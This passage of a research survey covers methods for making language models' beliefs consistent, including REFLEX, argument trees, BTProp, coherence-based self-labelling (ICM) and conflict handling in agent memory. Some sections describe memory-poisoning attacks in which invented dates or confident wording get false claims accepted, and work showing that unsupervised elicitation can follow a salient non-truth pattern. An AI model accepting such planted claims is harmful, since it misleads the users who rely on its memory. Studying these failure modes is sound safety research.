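REFLEX eliminated between 65% and 76% of the rule violations. The changes in accuracy amount to about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz, so REFLEX must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Accuracy rose clearly, from 78.6% to 81.8%, only on the development questions used to tune the system. That gain probably came at least partly from fitting the settings to those questions.

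Much of the improvement in consistency depended on the links between statements and their negations. Removing these links lowered consistency on the development questions from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the rules that came from explanations lowered it only to 93.8%.

### How REFLEX went wrong

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX had answered incorrectly and estimated how often each cause occurred.

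REFLEX's graph lacked an important rule in about 30% of cases. For example, REFLEX chose the lung when asked which of these a human cannot survive losing: the liver, a lung or a kidney. Its graph had no rule that a person can live with only one lung.

False beliefs that the solver failed to correct played a part in another 30%. One question asks which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water: river deltas, mountain glaciers or tropical seas. The model correctly denied that river deltas could. But it also firmly believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, both of which are false. The paper doesn't give the confidences, so suppose they were 0.9 for the correct denial, 0.98 for each false belief and 0.99 for the rule connecting them:

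| Possible repair | Penalty |
|---|---|
| **Accept that river deltas could always provide fresh water** | **0.41** |
| Discard the rule | 0.71 |
| Reject "a river delta is a kind of water reservoir" | 0.84 |
| Reject "a water reservoir could always provide fresh water" | 0.84 |

The solver followed its instructions but overturned the only correct belief among the three. If the model had been more certain of the false premises, the mistake would have been even harder to avoid. A firmly held belief that contradicted one of those premises, such as that some reservoirs hold salt water, might have changed the result.

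A model can form a false belief like this even if everything in its training text is correct. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) uses the term *implicit* for beliefs that a model puts together from several pieces of information, such as the belief that swallows are fish. It proposes identifying false beliefs and then removing them from the model by *unlearning*. REFLEX leaves the model unchanged, so Entailer would still affirm the same false premises if asked again.

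Bad rules accounted for about 10% of the errors. For instance, the model reasoned that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and spiders are animals. Ambiguous statements accounted for a similar share. In the question about reservoirs, the model also rejected mountain glaciers, the expected answer, because glaciers will not *always* be there. The last 10% or so came from questions with several acceptable answers, such as what could fill a beach ball, where both oxygen and water are correct. The errors in these last two groups come partly from the answer key, and a better way of choosing between beliefs would not help.

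### Why did explanations help only one of the systems?

The two studies used different models, questions and methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. One likely reason is that GPT-3 had more room to improve. Its direct answers were only 4 to 10 points better than a coin toss, and simpler ways of making it write down relevant facts also helped, with one raising its accuracy on CREAK from 60.3% to 75.4%. Entailer already got between 74% and 80% of its multiple-choice questions right. Its baseline also compared the confidence of all the options, which settles many contradictions between them without any explanations.

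Maieutic prompting also had a second source of information, the entailment model, and scored about seven points lower without it. In REFLEX, Entailer supplied the answers, the premises and the rules, so a misconception about reservoirs could affect all three.

Later experiments separated a model's direct judgement from its explanations. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, asked models for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and for a score between 0 and 1 for each argument. In some tests, each argument also got a supporter and an attacker of its own. If the claim starts with a score v, the support has strength s and the attack has strength a, the final score is:

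- v + (1 − v)(s − a) when the support is stronger
- v − v(a − s) when the attack is stronger

The system classifies a claim as true if its final score is above 0.5. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model Mixtral gave the supporting argument a score of 0.85 and the opposing argument 0.70. These scores would raise a neutral starting score of 0.5 to 0.575. The system's actual result was 0.75, so the claim started at about 0.7 and would have counted as true without any arguments.

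When every claim starts at 0.5, the arguments alone decide. When it starts at the model's own confidence, they only adjust it. The ranges below cover trees with one and two levels:

| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Arguments alone | Arguments and own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74–78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step reasoning | 77% | 66–67% | 74–75% |
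| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62–65% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74–76% | 80–83% |

For these models, the direct answer was usually more informative than the arguments. Combining the arguments with the model's confidence did better than the direct answer only on common misconceptions, where seeing the opposing argument may be most useful.

In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) merged arguments from three small models, had GPT-4o mini score them, and found the same pattern. Accuracy rose by 13 points on average when GPT-4o mini also rated the claim itself. A second level of arguments raised accuracy by about one point when GPT-4o mini rated the claim and lowered it by about one point when it didn't, whereas with GPT-3 the second level had added eleven points. The best version was 3.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone on misconceptions and 1 point more accurate on multi-step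 claims, but 2.7 points less accurate on medicine, perhaps because the small models had less medical knowledge.

The scores for the arguments can come from any measure of confidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model directly for a score with three methods based on repeated samples. Asking directly was best in 25 of 36 tests and not significantly worse than the best in the others. Repeated samples may do worse because a long argument can vary between samples even if the model's confidence doesn't change. The models were small, and the researchers ran each test only once.

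Argument trees also let a person read the arguments and change the score of a bad one, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. The formula guarantees that lowering an attack's score never lowers the claim's score. Freedman and colleagues show a case in which a person finds a fallacious attack in the tree and reduces its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes a wrong "false" into a correct "true".

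### Belief trees that allow for false confidence

REFLEX made its mistake about river deltas because it gave too much weight to the model's high-confidence beliefs. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, measured how reliable such confidence is. Their method, BTProp, builds a tree of related statements. It treats the truth of each statement as unknown and the model's confidence as imperfect evidence of it.

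The confidence scores were tested on 120 examples with known answers. Of the true statements, 65% scored 0.9 or more, but so did 32% of the false ones, so a score that high only doubles the odds that a statement is true. Scores below 0.2 went to 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

Hou and colleagues illustrate the method with a true statement about what determines a star's temperature, to which the model gives a confidence of only 0.1. They add one statement that it implies and one that contradicts it. The model is confident in the first and doubts the second, both correctly. Their measured frequencies let us calculate how far this should change our minds:

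1. Before looking at the related statements, the chance that the target is true is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30), or 29%.
2. If the target is true, the implied statement must be true as well, and high confidence in it has a probability of 0.65. If the target is false, the implied statement could be either, and the probability is the average of 0.65 and 0.32, which is 0.485.
3. For the contradicting statement, low confidence has a probability of 0.30 if the target is true and 0.21 if it is false.
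4. Multiplying gives 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234 for "true" and 0.30 × 0.485 × 0.21 = 0.0306 for "false", which makes the chance of "true" 43%.

Two helpful statements therefore do not outweigh the model's doubt, but a second pair with the same confidences would raise the chance to 59%.

Hou and colleagues tested BTProp on finding false passages in scientific text. With GPT-3.5 it reached an AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.755 for the model's direct confidence. The kind of related statement made a large difference:

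| Related statements used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (direct confidence) | 0.755 |
| Parts of the original statement | 0.679 |
| Supporting and contradicting premises | 0.702 |
| Corrected versions of the statement | 0.774 |
| All three kinds | 0.791 |

Of these, premises for and against a statement are the most similar to maieutic prompting's explanations. On their own they made the result worse, but corrected versions helped most. To produce the corrected versions, the program turns the statement into a question, such as "What is the freezing point of water on Mount Everest?", and checks whether the model's new answers match.

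The researchers also tried maieutic prompting on this text. Its F1 for finding false passages was 27.2 with GPT-3.5 and 22.9 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 42.1 and 44.0 for direct confidence. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1, and maieutic prompting returns only "true" or "false", so it has no cut-off to tune. Still, the advantage it had with GPT-3 on common-sense questions didn't carry over to this text.

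BTProp assumes that the premises under a statement are independent once we know whether the statement is true. If four premises repeat one misconception, it counts the same mistake four times, as BeliefBank did with the weak rules about rats and cats. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a network with additional hidden variables to represent how the factors in a decision depend on one another. The network's probabilities come from the language model, so they may contain its misconceptions too. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. It compares the probabilities a model states with those calculated from a graph, without assuming that either is reliable.

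### Would newer models fail the negation check?

Maieutic prompting, REFLEX, BTProp and the argument trees were all tested on models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models contradict themselves less often when a question is negated. In Gu and Chen's tests, five models, including GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, answered both a logic question and its negation correctly in 94.6% to 99.1% of cases. If newer models were as consistent about their own explanations, nearly every branch of a maieutic tree would end at the first explanation, and the second round of questions, which produced the whole gain over voting on Com2Sense, would rarely happen. The remaining false explanations would mostly be ones the model held consistently, which the check accepts.

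The failures that do occur may be due more to the wording of the negation than to the model's uncertainty. Maieutic prompting can negate an explanation by putting "It is wrong to say that" in front of it. If the explanation already contains "not", the result is a double negation, which GPT-5.4-mini handled much less reliably than a simple negation.

Reasoning can also lead a model to wrongly withhold an answer. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. The share of these question groups in which it got every version right fell from 92% to 20%, although for groups with nested negations it rose from 50% to 94%. A model that gives this reply to both a statement and its negation hasn't contradicted itself, but it hasn't accepted one and rejected the other either. A program that treated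 this as a failed check would keep asking for explanations of a statement on which the model hadn't taken a position.

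## Can the most coherent set of answers be used as training labels?

The repairs described so far leave the language model unchanged, so it can give the same wrong answer when asked again. Training the model on the repaired answers could prevent that. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for the most coherent set of answers and trained models on it. On several tests, this worked about as well as training on an answer key, but later experiments showed that the most coherent labels can follow a pattern unrelated to truth.

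### Scoring a set of labels

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels each statement in a collection true or false. It uses a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures *mutual predictability*. The program hides one label, shows the model all the others as worked examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

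Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of statements. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other makes the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which allows four consistent labellings. Two of these favour either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so the labels for one pair don't help to predict the labels for the other. The remaining two are more predictable, and the one that favours honesty and correct code scores highest because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

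The contradiction term is weak. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction costs 2 points. With α at 50, the researchers' usual starting value, raising the probability of one label from 0.50 to 0.53 gains 2.9. The search therefore uses a separate routine to remove contradictions:

1. The program gives eight statements random labels and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, preferably one that a rule links to a labelled statement. It may also pick one that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
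3. It assigns the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
4. It resolves any contradictions this creates.
5. It keeps the changes if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps them with probability e^(Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Step 5 has to accept some labels that lower P(D), because every new label adds a negative number to it. A label with probability 0.9 lowers P(D) by 5.3, unless it makes other labels more predictable. The program would accept a drop of that size 59% of the time at the start but only 1% after 2,560 steps.

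### Two answers to one arithmetic problem

The routine in step 4 picks which answer to treat as wrong. Suppose Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and gives the rest to five friends, who get eight each. One solution adds 10 and 40 and gets 5 pencils per box. Another leaves out the ten he kept and gets 4. Both solutions are currently labeled "true".

The routine samples this contradictory pair and lists the consistent ways to label it. There are three, since both solutions could be wrong. It then scores each option together with the rest of the set. With α = 50, twenty other labels and invented probabilities, the scores are:

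| "5 pencils" | "4 pencils" | Probabilities of these two labels | Log-probability of the other twenty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.4 and 0.2 | −4.0 | −328 |
| **true** | **false** | 0.8 and 0.8 | −3.0 | **−172** |
| false | true | 0.6 and 0.6 | −5.0 | −301 |
| false | false | 0.2 and 0.4 | −3.4 | −296 |

The routine accepts "5 pencils" and rejects "4 pencils" because this combination scores higher than the other options and the current labels. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence in each solution by itself. Without any examples, the model might give the wrong solution 0.6 and the right one 0.5, so keeping the more confident answer would select the wrong one. ICM rejects the label that fits worst with all the others. If the others followed a different pattern, it could reject the correct solution.

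*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the most probable pair of answers includes neither question's most probable answer. Mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for burgers or for fries, but mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and no other combination exceeds 0.175.

For data too long to fit in one prompt, Wen and colleagues used a simpler version. They trained a model on most of the labels and used it to relabel the rest. When answers conflicted, they kept the most confident one and changed the others to match. This again settles conflicts by confidence, although after the first round the confidence comes from a model trained on the other labels.

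### Accuracy without an answer key

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chatbot responses ranked by helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca). A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. They trained Llama models on labels from different sources and measured accuracy on new examples:

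| Task | No training | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Human labels or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Blog posts | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For Alpaca, the last column uses labels from individual crowd workers, and ICM's labels were better. For the blog posts, it uses information from the bloggers themselves, which five human annotators got right only about 60% of the time.

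The researchers also used ICM to train a *reward model*, which scores responses during a chatbot's training. On average, the resulting assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their earlier summary, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. ICM's advantage over good human labels therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

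ICM's labels also worked better than labels of equal accuracy whose errors were random. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same on four datasets about the values of different groups. On these datasets, ICM's labels worked as well as the true ones when used as examples in a prompt. In a survey of opinions by country, though, the examples helped with Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Coherent labels probably help by showing the model which task to do, even when some of them are wrong.

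### Which part of ICM does the work?

Without the consistency rules, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every statement the same label. Such labels are perfectly predictable from one another, but they are useless. Wen and colleagues see the rules mainly as protection against this kind of failure, and credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

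Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including the ICM researcher Fabien Roger, reached a different conclusion in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). Their simplest method, putting examples with random labels in the prompt, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones, probably because any examples show the model what the task looks like. A second method had the model label examples, resolved contradictions in favour of the most confident answer, and reused the labels as examples for the next round. Training on these labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels, without ICM's compute-intensive search.

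They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key, because it required two responses to the same question to get the same label whenever both were right or both were wrong. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. If a model can rule out London, the rule leads it to label the other three correctly too. This may have inflated the 90.9% result, which was not fully label-free.

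When other researchers ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched their own. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have required correct labels to identify the peak. Qiu and colleagues recommend early stopping for a related method, which would have the same problem.

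A mentor of follow-up tests commented on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the researchers' own post about ICM, that they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had replicated the work, agreed that consistency seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability.

### When the labels follow something other than truth

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM could not solve. The correct answer was the poem that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connects the sun with poetic quality. They conclude that the method can find only concepts that are already *salient* (prominent) to the model.

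A more serious problem arises when something else is more salient than truth. Suppose a professor offers an answer to every problem like Arnel's and is right half the time. Labeling as correct whichever solution matches the professor's answer never breaks a rule, because the professor gives only one answer to each problem. The labels are also easy to predict from one another, so they are perfectly coherent even though half of them are wrong.

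Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They added a professor's opinion to GSM8K problems, and the professor agreed at random with one of two solutions. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Unusual punctuation or verb tenses reduced accuracy much less, presumably because they are less salient.

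The researchers also tested whether the methods could label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. For almost every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, which mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions, which have no correct answer, as to the mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly. The researchers used repeated self-labelling instead of ICM because it needs less computation and is similarly accurate, so how ICM itself would do on these tests is unknown.

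The commenter who replicated ICM saw a similar effect with everyday moral dilemmas. When asked to explain its labels, the system described one group as showing restraint and keeping to principles, and the other as being assertive and taking risks for a moral end, a distinction nobody had asked for.

Qiu and colleagues have a theory that fits both the successes and the failures. They study methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and select answers that are easy to predict together. They prove that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's estimate of what is predictable most closely matches the process that produces the true answers. The useful information therefore comes from pretraining, and the search only extracts it. If a misconception is more predictable under the model than the truth is, the search can select the misconception.

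### Training a model to obey rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train a model on the rules directly. A *loss* is a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. Their *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of answers the rule allows.

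For "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet", only one combination breaks the rule. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and "feet" 0.4. The rule then holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78. Either of two changes would reduce it:

| "Bird" | "Feet" | Loss from the rule alone | Loss if "bird" is known to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
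| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | **0.21** |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.06** | 3.22 |

The rule alone slightly favours the last row, in which the model denies that a sparrow is a bird. Calanzone and colleagues therefore also supply known facts. If "bird" must be true, only the combination with both statements true is allowed, and denying "bird" incurs a large penalty. The labelled fact determines which answer is wrong. ICM has no such facts, so it relies on the other labels.

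The method needs correct rules, some labelled facts and access to the model's weights. It also assumes that the probabilities of the statements are independent given the model's internal state. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on BeliefBank's rules and some of its labelled facts, then tested it on other animals and plants:

| Training | F1 on facts | Consistency with negations | Consistency with if-then rules |
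|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Facts and if-then rules | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All of these | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Accuracy rose along with consistency under some kinds of training but not others. Training only on the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers made the model more consistent about negations but less accurate. (The paper's text reports a 19% gain in accuracy, but its figures show a 19% drop.) The most accurate model almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Training on everything improved both accuracy and consistency, though BeliefBank's partly rule-based answer key may inflate the F1 scores.

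The same approach with Macaw-Large reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD, and answered faster because it needed no solver. With three-quarters of the labelled facts, however, ordinary training did slightly better, reaching 0.97 against 0.95.

### When training makes a mistake permanent

BeliefBank keeps its corrections in a separate memory, so someone who discovers a bad rule can fix it and run the solver again. Training, however, changes the model itself. If ICM labels the correct solution to Arnel's problem as wrong and the model is trained on that label, it may then reject the solution consistently and with high confidence. The contradiction, which was the only warning, would be gone, and comparing confidences would favour the wrong answer.

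The mistake can also spread to new cases. Calanzone and colleagues want a model to infer that a cockerel can fly after learning that an albatross can. A model trained on "birds fly" as a strict rule could infer that penguins can fly in the same way. The researchers warn that incorrect rules can damage consistency and fluency, and that someone could deliberately use false rules to steer a model's conclusions.

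Repeatedly training a model on its own labels can also make it less accurate. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Most of the self-labelling methods did not improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still brought no improvement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training on a model's own signals is useful on small datasets but can scale only so far.

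Canavan and colleagues point out that these failures may go unnoticed, because the method is most useful where nobody has correct labels to test it with. A cautious user could first put the labels in a prompt as examples, as Wen and colleagues did in some of their tests, because wrong labels would then affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Before training, the user could also save the original model and check some of the changed labels against outside evidence.

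## What should a system with a memory do when a new statement contradicts an old one?

Answers given together all describe the world at the same moment, but a stored statement may have been true and gone out of date, so a new statement can contradict it without either being a mistake. The facts about animals and plants in BeliefBank's memory hardly ever change, but a user's city does. Suppose an assistant stored "the user lives in Sydney" in March, and a message in September places the user in San Francisco. At least four explanations are possible:

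| What happened | City in March | City now |
|---|---|---|
| The user moved | Sydney | San Francisco |
| The March record was a mistake | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| The September message is a mistake | Sydney | Sydney |
| The user divides the year between the two | Sydney | depends on the month |

The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contradictions that come from changes over time, corrections of errors, and statements that hold in different contexts. It warns against resolving them all by keeping the newest statement.

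The text sometimes shows which explanation is right. "I moved in June" signals an update, but "lives in San Francisco" alone doesn't. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, built a program that accepts a conflict as an update only if the text puts the two statements in order and names an event that links them, such as the revision of a guideline. It also checks for signs of manipulation. If it finds neither an update nor manipulation, it leaves the conflict unresolved. On 2,400 constructed conflicts, it recognised 83% of the real updates and mistook 7% of the manipulated claims for updates. When attackers invented a date, an event and supporting details, and tuned the text to the program's criteria, it mistook 16% of the manipulated claims for updates. If the program retrieves only the false version, it can't recover the true one.

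### Four policies for one change of city

*The latest statement takes priority.* The assistant switches to San Francisco, which is correct if the user moved or the March record was a mistake, but wrong if the September message is the mistake. AGM theory gives new information the same priority. The assistant doesn't have to delete the old record. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that archives it and links it to its replacement.

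*The most reliable source wins.* If the March record came from the user and the September message from a stranger, the assistant keeps Sydney. In a system described in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026), a team's records outrank an individual's, and recency matters only between records of the same type and validity. A fixed ranking like this gives the wrong answer when the lower-ranked source is the first to report a real change.

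The assistant can keep both statements with their dates, which lets it still answer questions about March. But someone who wants a restaurant for tonight needs one city, so the assistant also needs a rule for choosing which statement to use now.

The system can withhold judgement. Under a prompt in *SubtleMemory* (2026), a newer statement overrides an older one only if the text marks it as an update, a correction or the current state. Otherwise the model should report the conflict. Yang, Xu and colleagues wrote 541 cases that the stored memories alone could not settle for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026). If the memories disagree about which city the user is in, for example, a good reply might give separate advice for each city or ask where the user is. The five models they tested were better at noticing such conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question.

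A single accuracy score can hide which mistakes a system makes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) therefore measures separately how well a system accepts valid updates and how well it keeps memories that should stay. A system that believed every new message would do well at accepting updates but badly at keeping those memories.

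### Weighting statements by reliability

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that stores a probability for each possible value, such as each city, and updates it with Bayes' theorem. Each statement has a reliability r, which the calculation treats as the probability that the statement names the right city. The wrong cities share the remaining 1 − r.

Suppose the memory gives Sydney 80% and San Francisco 20%, and a new message names San Francisco. The reliabilities below are the averages that Singh's program gave to confident and hedged statements:

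| New message | Reliability | San Francisco : Sydney | San Francisco afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She's definitely in San Francisco" | 0.95 | 0.2 × 0.95 : 0.8 × 0.05 | 83% |
| "Maybe she's in San Francisco" | 0.23 | 0.2 × 0.23 : 0.8 × 0.77 | 7% |

The hedged message makes San Francisco less likely than before. With two possible cities, a message with reliability below 0.5 lowers the probability of the city it names, which makes sense only if such messages are wrong more often than right.

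The Bayesian calculation did not help on ordinary conversations. Singh compared it with "the latest wins" on 385 questions about three long conversations. A language model graded the answers and accepted 69.6% with Bayesian updating and 72.5% with "the latest wins". The system had given every statement the same reliability, and the conversations rarely contained contradictory statements of different quality.

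Singh then added a step that estimated reliability from wording. "Maybe" and "I think" lowered it, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. The new test had 60 scenarios in which statements of varying confidence, some of them false, described something that could change. The table shows how often each method gave the correct current value:

| Scenarios | Weighted by reliability | Latest wins | Most frequent wins | Language model reads everything |
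|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some noise | 100% | 42% | 100% | 75% |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 100% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| False statements confident, true ones hedged | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

Averaged over the first four rows, weighting by reliability scored 100%, the language model 90% and "the latest wins" 67%. When something had simply changed, "the latest wins" did as well as weighting. Singh wrote the first four kinds of scenario so that confident wording went with truth. In the last row this was reversed, and the weighted memory was always wrong. The perfect scores show that the calculation works when the reliabilities are good, but they don't show that confident people are usually right.

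Anyone who controls the wording can also make a false statement seem reliable. False statements such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" got an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability at the trust assigned to its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a source with trust 0.2 never overturned a belief that four trusted statements supported, whereas a single false statement always overturned it under "the latest wins". But the cap also weakens true corrections. When these came from a source with trust 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, so the system didn't have to work out which sources to trust.

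### What falls with a withdrawn statement

Once the assistant accepts that the user has moved, it also has to reconsider anything it concluded from the Sydney record, such as how the user commutes. Doyle's truth maintenance system did this in 1979 by following the recorded reasons for each belief. Two projects from October 2026 apply the idea to language-model agents.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe an assistant that publishes software. It verified a library that relied on a model, which in turn relied on a signing key, and stored the result. Many sessions later the user mentioned a notice revoking the key, and later still asked the assistant to publish the library. The notice didn't mention the library, so the assistant trusted the stored result and published the library. Every record had been true when the assistant wrote it, but the library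 would no longer have passed verification.

Their system, Tether, stores with each result the exact versions of the items it depends on. Before showing the assistant a result, it follows these links through the whole memory. If it finds a failure, it marks the result as unsettled, and the assistant can run the check again. The researchers tested this on 720 simulated requests. The middle column covers items that should have failed because of something they depended on:

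| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the assistant checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts | 62% | 1.08 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Marking every stored result as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks.

A language model extracts Tether's links from the conversation. In this test, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the check. Tether published 9.4% of the failing items when users stated dependencies in an earlier session and 22.1% when they stated them in a later one. Missing links were the main cause. The assistant published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

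Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use a move from Sydney to San Francisco as an example. Their system keeps old records and gives each one of four states. Suppose the memory contains the following:

| Record | Depends on | State after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Sydney | – | superseded |
| The user commutes by ferry | living in Sydney | needs verification |
| Plan: meet clients near the ferry terminal | commuting by ferry | historical only |
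| The user is vegetarian | – | active |

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated assumption, such as one about cafés near the user's flat in Sydney. PACMI's advantage was mostly due to a separate step that checks questions for such assumptions. Without that step, it got 50 of the 100 such questions wrong instead of 3. Removing the step that spreads a change along the links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually received the new evidence anyway. Keeping old records clearly mattered, since a system that rewrote them answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

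PACMI took its dependency links from the researchers' annotations, so the test doesn't show whether a system could find them itself. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to recover these links from conversations. For each possible link, StateGraph asks a language model whether the conclusion would still hold without the premise. It also keeps a conclusion that has other support. If the user's employer is still in Sydney, for instance, reminders on Sydney time may still be right. On 50 cases the researchers wrote, its F1 for finding the correct links was only 62%.

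Tether and PACMI identify what to reconsider after a statement fails, but neither determines which of two conflicting statements is false. Tether treats its verification tool's results and the notices that users pass on as correct, and in PACMI's tests the new evidence is always correct. If the message about San Francisco were wrong, PACMI's links would also cast doubt on a correct record of the user's commute.

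Even a perfect method for tracing which conclusions depend on a statement doesn't determine which of two contradictory statements to reject. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Grounded Continuation* that their program finds exactly the conclusions recorded as depending on a withdrawn statement. In one of their tests, later facts replaced 35–40% of the facts, and the current value was always the right answer, so the test's design had already settled which statement to reject.

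### When a document contradicts the model

A model's training is also a kind of memory, and a document in the prompt may contradict it. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue against always following the document or always trusting the model. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If a share π of the documents is right, following them scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1 on average. Suppose too that the model's own answers are right 70% of the time whatever the documents contain, so ignoring the documents always scores 0.4:

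| Share of documents that are right | Follow the document | Ignore the document |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | **0.4** |
| 50% | 0 | **0.4** |
| 90% | **0.8** | 0.4 |

Each rule is a straight line on a graph. Someone who knows π can switch rules at 70% and do at least as well as either rule everywhere. Pham and Tran prove that the same holds for any rule that ignores π, if situations differ only in how many documents are right.

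The size of the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. AdaCAD gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and wrong documents, that weight averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. On 267 questions that the model could answer correctly alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time after a wrong document. Without AdaCAD, the same model answered wrongly 20% of the time after reading the document, and usually declined to answer.

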